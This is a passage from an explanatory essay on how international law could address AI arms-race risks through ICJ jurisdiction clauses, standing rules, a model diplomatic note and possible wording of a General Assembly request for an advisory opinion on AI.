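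| United Kingdom | Yes | Excludes most nuclear claims and requires six months' notice |
| India | Yes | Excludes measures for national security and defence |
| Canada | Yes | Narrowed in 2023; requires six months' notice |
| Germany | Yes | Narrowed in October 2025 |
| Japan | Yes | Excludes disputes over the living resources of the sea |

Governments often reconsider their consent after another state sues them. France ended its acceptance while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests, and the United States did so after the Court ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case. *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026) explains that Germany's new declaration was a response to Nicaragua's case over Gaza. Canada still has a declaration, but *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) describes the 2023 changes to it as an effective withdrawal.

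The United Kingdom replaced its declaration in February 2017, less than five months after it had defeated the Marshall Islands' claim. Alan Duncan, a Foreign Office minister, referred to that case when he told Parliament about the change in a statement on the International Court of Justice. The International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) reproduces the new text. Several of its exclusions would affect a claim about AI:

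- No state that is or has been a member of the Commonwealth can sue under the declaration. This rules out Australia, India and many small island states.
- A claimant must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction at least twelve months before it sues. It must also give the United Kingdom six months' written notice of the claim and of its intention to go to court.
- The declaration excludes any claim that is substantially the same as one that any state has already brought. A weak first case about AI could therefore block a stronger one later.
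- It excludes claims connected with nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states have consented and take part in the case.

The nuclear exclusion does not mention AI, so it would not cover a claim about the computing power used to train models. It probably would cover a claim about AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. The exclusion does not affect treaties that separately send disputes to the Court. BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons*, a commentary by a British think tank, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that no state can now bring a case against the United Kingdom over its nuclear weapons, even if the United Kingdom fires them.

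The United Kingdom can also add exclusions with immediate effect. A claimant has to give the United Kingdom six months' notice, and it could exclude claims about AI at any time during that period.

A treaty clause is harder to escape, because withdrawing from a treaty usually takes time. Colombia renounced a regional treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction, but Nicaragua filed its case just before the withdrawal took effect (Tomka, 2016, *Separate Opinion of Judge Tomka*). If the United States and China ever agree to negotiate limits on AI, a clause of this kind would be the most realistic way for a court to rule on whether they had negotiated, though neither country is likely to want such a clause.

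### When other states are missing from the case

Even a state that has consented can object that the case is really about another state that is not a party. The leading precedent is *Monetary Gold* (1954). In 1943 German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war, Britain, France and the United States controlled the gold. Britain wanted it as compensation that Albania owed for the Corfu Channel incident. Italy also claimed it, arguing that Albania had unlawfully seized Italian property, and sued the three governments.

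The Court refused to decide Italy's claim because it would first have had to rule that Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Under the rule from this case, the Court will not decide a claim if an absent state's legal interests form "the very subject-matter" of the decision.

The rule does not bar every case that involves the conduct of a state that is not a party. In 1992 the Court allowed Nauru to sue Australia over phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with Britain and New Zealand. A judgment against Australia might suggest that the other two were also responsible, but the Court did not have to decide their responsibility first.

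In the Marshall Islands case, the United Kingdom argued that the dispute involved the essential interests of the other nuclear-armed states. The International Court of Justice did not decide this objection. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* argues that the Court should have ruled on it, and *Nuclear Weapons Before the International Court of Justice* (Awmee, 2018) describes it as a more credible ground for dismissal than the lack of a dispute. Crawford regarded it as an issue for the merits. His approach seems the best of the three, because a court cannot tell whether it must judge Russia's conduct until it knows exactly what the United Kingdom did wrong. If the United Kingdom had ignored every invitation to talks, for example, the Court could find a breach without deciding whether Russia had done the same.

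Tomka considered the claim inadmissible because, in his view, the Court could not assess one nuclear power without hearing from the others. He reasoned that a state disarms only if its rivals do, so its position in talks depends on theirs. He expressly distinguished this objection from the *Monetary Gold* rule.

Tomka's argument is serious when the dispute is about the content of negotiations. If Arden rejects a cap on AI training because it believes Brevia would cheat, a court can hardly assess that excuse without learning what inspections Brevia would accept. The argument is much weaker if Arden refuses to meet at all. Arden gives up no security by sending a delegation, and the Court can find from Arden's own letters that Arden did not send one.

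His view also has the awkward consequence that a single state could protect all the others from judgment by staying away from the Court. Tomka attributed this to a "rather unsatisfactory" system in which jurisdiction depends on consent. The United Kingdom's new declaration has much the same effect on nuclear claims, because it requires all five nuclear-weapon states to be parties to the case.

The difficulty largely disappears if Arden and Brevia have a treaty with each other and one sues the other, because both are then parties to the case. It is greatest when a third state sues only one of them.

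### Who could sue over an obligation owed to all

A state normally sues because another state has injured it. If an Arden AI agent shuts down Brevian hospitals, Brevia has a complaint of its own. A country that has suffered no such injury needs another basis for suing over a failure to negotiate.

In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the Court said that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, and that all states have a legal interest in them. Its examples included the prohibitions of aggression and genocide. It later applied a similar idea to treaties in which every party has a common interest in the others' compliance. In 2012 it allowed Belgium to sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture without deciding whether Belgium had a special interest in the case. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although the victims were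 not Gambian.

The same reasoning would probably work for a treaty in which many states promised to negotiate limits on AI, provided that the promise protected a common interest and was not just a bargain between two rivals. If the duty rests only on custom, the 2025 climate opinion supports a claim by a state that was not itself injured, but a court would first have to accept that the duty to negotiate on AI is also owed to everyone.

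A state's right to complain on behalf of all states does not give the Court jurisdiction. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal sued Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. The Court agreed that states owe respect for self-determination to all, but it dismissed the case because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction.

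### A small state's diplomatic note

Suppose a small island state, Calder, belongs to a treaty whose parties undertake to negotiate a limit on training compute. Arden is also a party and has refused to start. The treaty has no clause on disputes, but both states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and Arden's declaration has the same waiting periods as the British one. To meet the 2016 awareness test, Calder could send this note:

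> The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Calder presents its compliments to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Arden. Article 4 of the treaty requires Arden to negotiate in good faith a limit on the computing power used to train AI models. Since 1 March, Arden has declined four invitations to talks without giving reasons. Calder considers Arden to be in breach of Article 4. It asks Arden to propose a date for talks and to reply by 1 October. If the two governments cannot settle the matter, Calder intends to submit it to the International Court of Justice.

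The note is specific enough for the awareness test because it names the obligation, the conduct and the breach. Calder sets a date for a reply, which makes it easier for a court to treat silence as rejection. Arden's declaration, not the awareness test, requires the final sentence.

Calder should deliver the note to Arden's foreign ministry and keep proof of receipt. It can also ask the UN to circulate the text, but a speech at the UN should not replace the note. If Brevia has also refused to negotiate, Calder should send it a separate note that lists Brevia's own refusals.

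The timing depends on the declarations as well as the awareness test. The Marshall Islands deposited its declaration on 24 April 2013 and sued exactly a year later. Calder could deposit a declaration in January, send the note in July and sue the following January, so that the twelve-month and six-month periods overlap. If it waited until the declaration was a year old to send the note, it would have to wait another six months to sue.

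Arden might deny the breach, which would give Calder its dispute. It might offer talks in September, and Calder would then have what it asked for. Or it might amend its declaration the day after the note arrives, a risk that Tomka warned of and that Calder cannot avoid on these facts.

### Why the General Assembly is the body to ask

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court about any legal question. Other authorised bodies may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of their work. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, in view of the effects on health and the environment. In July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the WHO may deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health, for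 example by preparing hospitals. But it held that the question of legality fell outside the organisation's work, because those effects are the same whether or not the use of the weapons is lawful.

On the same day, the Court answered the General Assembly's question about the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Charter gives the Assembly a role in peace, security and disarmament, so the subject was clearly within the Assembly's competence.

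A specialised agency that asked the Court about an AI arms race would probably fail for the same reason as the WHO. The International Telecommunication Union, for instance, could ask about a state's duties towards telecommunications networks, but hardly about limits on military competition. The Security Council could ask, but any permanent member could try to veto the request. No state has a veto in the General Assembly.

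The Court may decline even a proper request if it has "compelling reasons", though it has never used this discretion to refuse. States sometimes object that a request is a way around a government's refusal to litigate. The United Kingdom made this argument about the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claims, but the Court still gave an opinion in 2019. A question about the duties of all states would be less open to this objection than one that named the United States and China.

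### How Vanuatu obtained the climate request

The climate request began in a university class. In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific signed a letter urging Pacific governments to seek an opinion from the Court. They founded an organisation to continue the campaign, and students from other regions formed another. Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021 and spent about eighteen months building a coalition. The resolution requesting the opinion had 132 states as co-sponsors, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus in March 2023.

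Vanuatu is not on the UN list of states that accept the Court's jurisdiction, so it could not have used a declaration to sue a large emitter. The advisory route let it get a ruling on the law without suing anyone.

The Court delivered its opinion in July 2025. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution that welcomed the opinion and called on states to comply with the obligations the Court identified. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General for a report on ways to advance compliance, according to the United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024). The report is due in 2027, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028.

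The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against, but China did not. No government had blocked the 2023 consensus to put the question to the Court, so some were evidently more willing to let the Court answer it than to endorse the answer.

The campaign would be harder to repeat for AI because experts still disagree about the danger and some states would fear that limits would keep them behind the leaders. In its resolutions on AI and autonomous weapons through 2025, the Assembly asked for reports, talks and a scientific panel, but not an advisory opinion.

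### Two ways to word a question on AI

The 1994 nuclear request was a yes-or-no question about legality. The 2023 climate request asked what obligations states have and what follows if they cause significant harm. An AI request could follow either model:

- **Version A:** "Does international law oblige States to negotiate limits on the development of frontier artificial intelligence?"
- **Version B:** "What are the obligations of States under international law to prevent significant harm to other States from the development of artificial intelligence within their jurisdiction or control, and to co-operate to that end?"

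| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the Court would start | Whether a specific duty to negotiate exists | General duties to prevent harm and to cooperate |
| Most likely answer | No general duty, with exceptions for particular treaties | A list of duties, such as assessing risks and consulting affected states |
| Main risk | A government could cite the "no" against any request for talks | The Court might say little about military competition |

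Version A is clearer but risky under current law. Version B would probably produce a more useful opinion for a state worried about accidents, because the Court could build on existing duties. Version B would also fit more easily with the Assembly's earlier work on civilian AI. But the judges could answer it at length without saying whether two rivals must discuss a limit on training compute.

The sponsors could reduce that risk by adding "including any obligation to negotiate" to Version B. The Court would then have to address whether such an obligation exists, but a negative answer would be only part of a longer opinion. The request should also define frontier AI, or states could spend the proceedings arguing about which models it covers.

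Wording does not completely control the answer, as the Court's unrequested conclusion on nuclear negotiations showed in 1996.

### What a non-binding opinion can change

The nuclear opinion changed legal arguments more than it changed what states did. In December 1996 the General Assembly called on all states to begin negotiations in 1997 on a convention to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons. Those talks did not begin that year, and the nuclear-armed states did not take part in the 2017 negotiations on a ban. Other governments could, however, repeat an authoritative sentence from the opinion in yearly resolutions, and the Marshall Islands based its cases on that sentence.

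It is too early to judge the climate opinion's effect on emissions. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* argues that by voting for the May 2026 resolution, states signalled that they accept the Court's conclusions as an accurate statement of the law. This reading is reasonable because the resolution calls for compliance with *obligations*, but governments' explanations of their votes would be better evidence.

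An opinion on AI would be most useful to a state in Calder's position if no treaty imposed the duty to negotiate. Calder could then cite the Court in its note as authority for the duty, and Arden would find it harder to reply that none exists. Arden could still refuse to appear in court.
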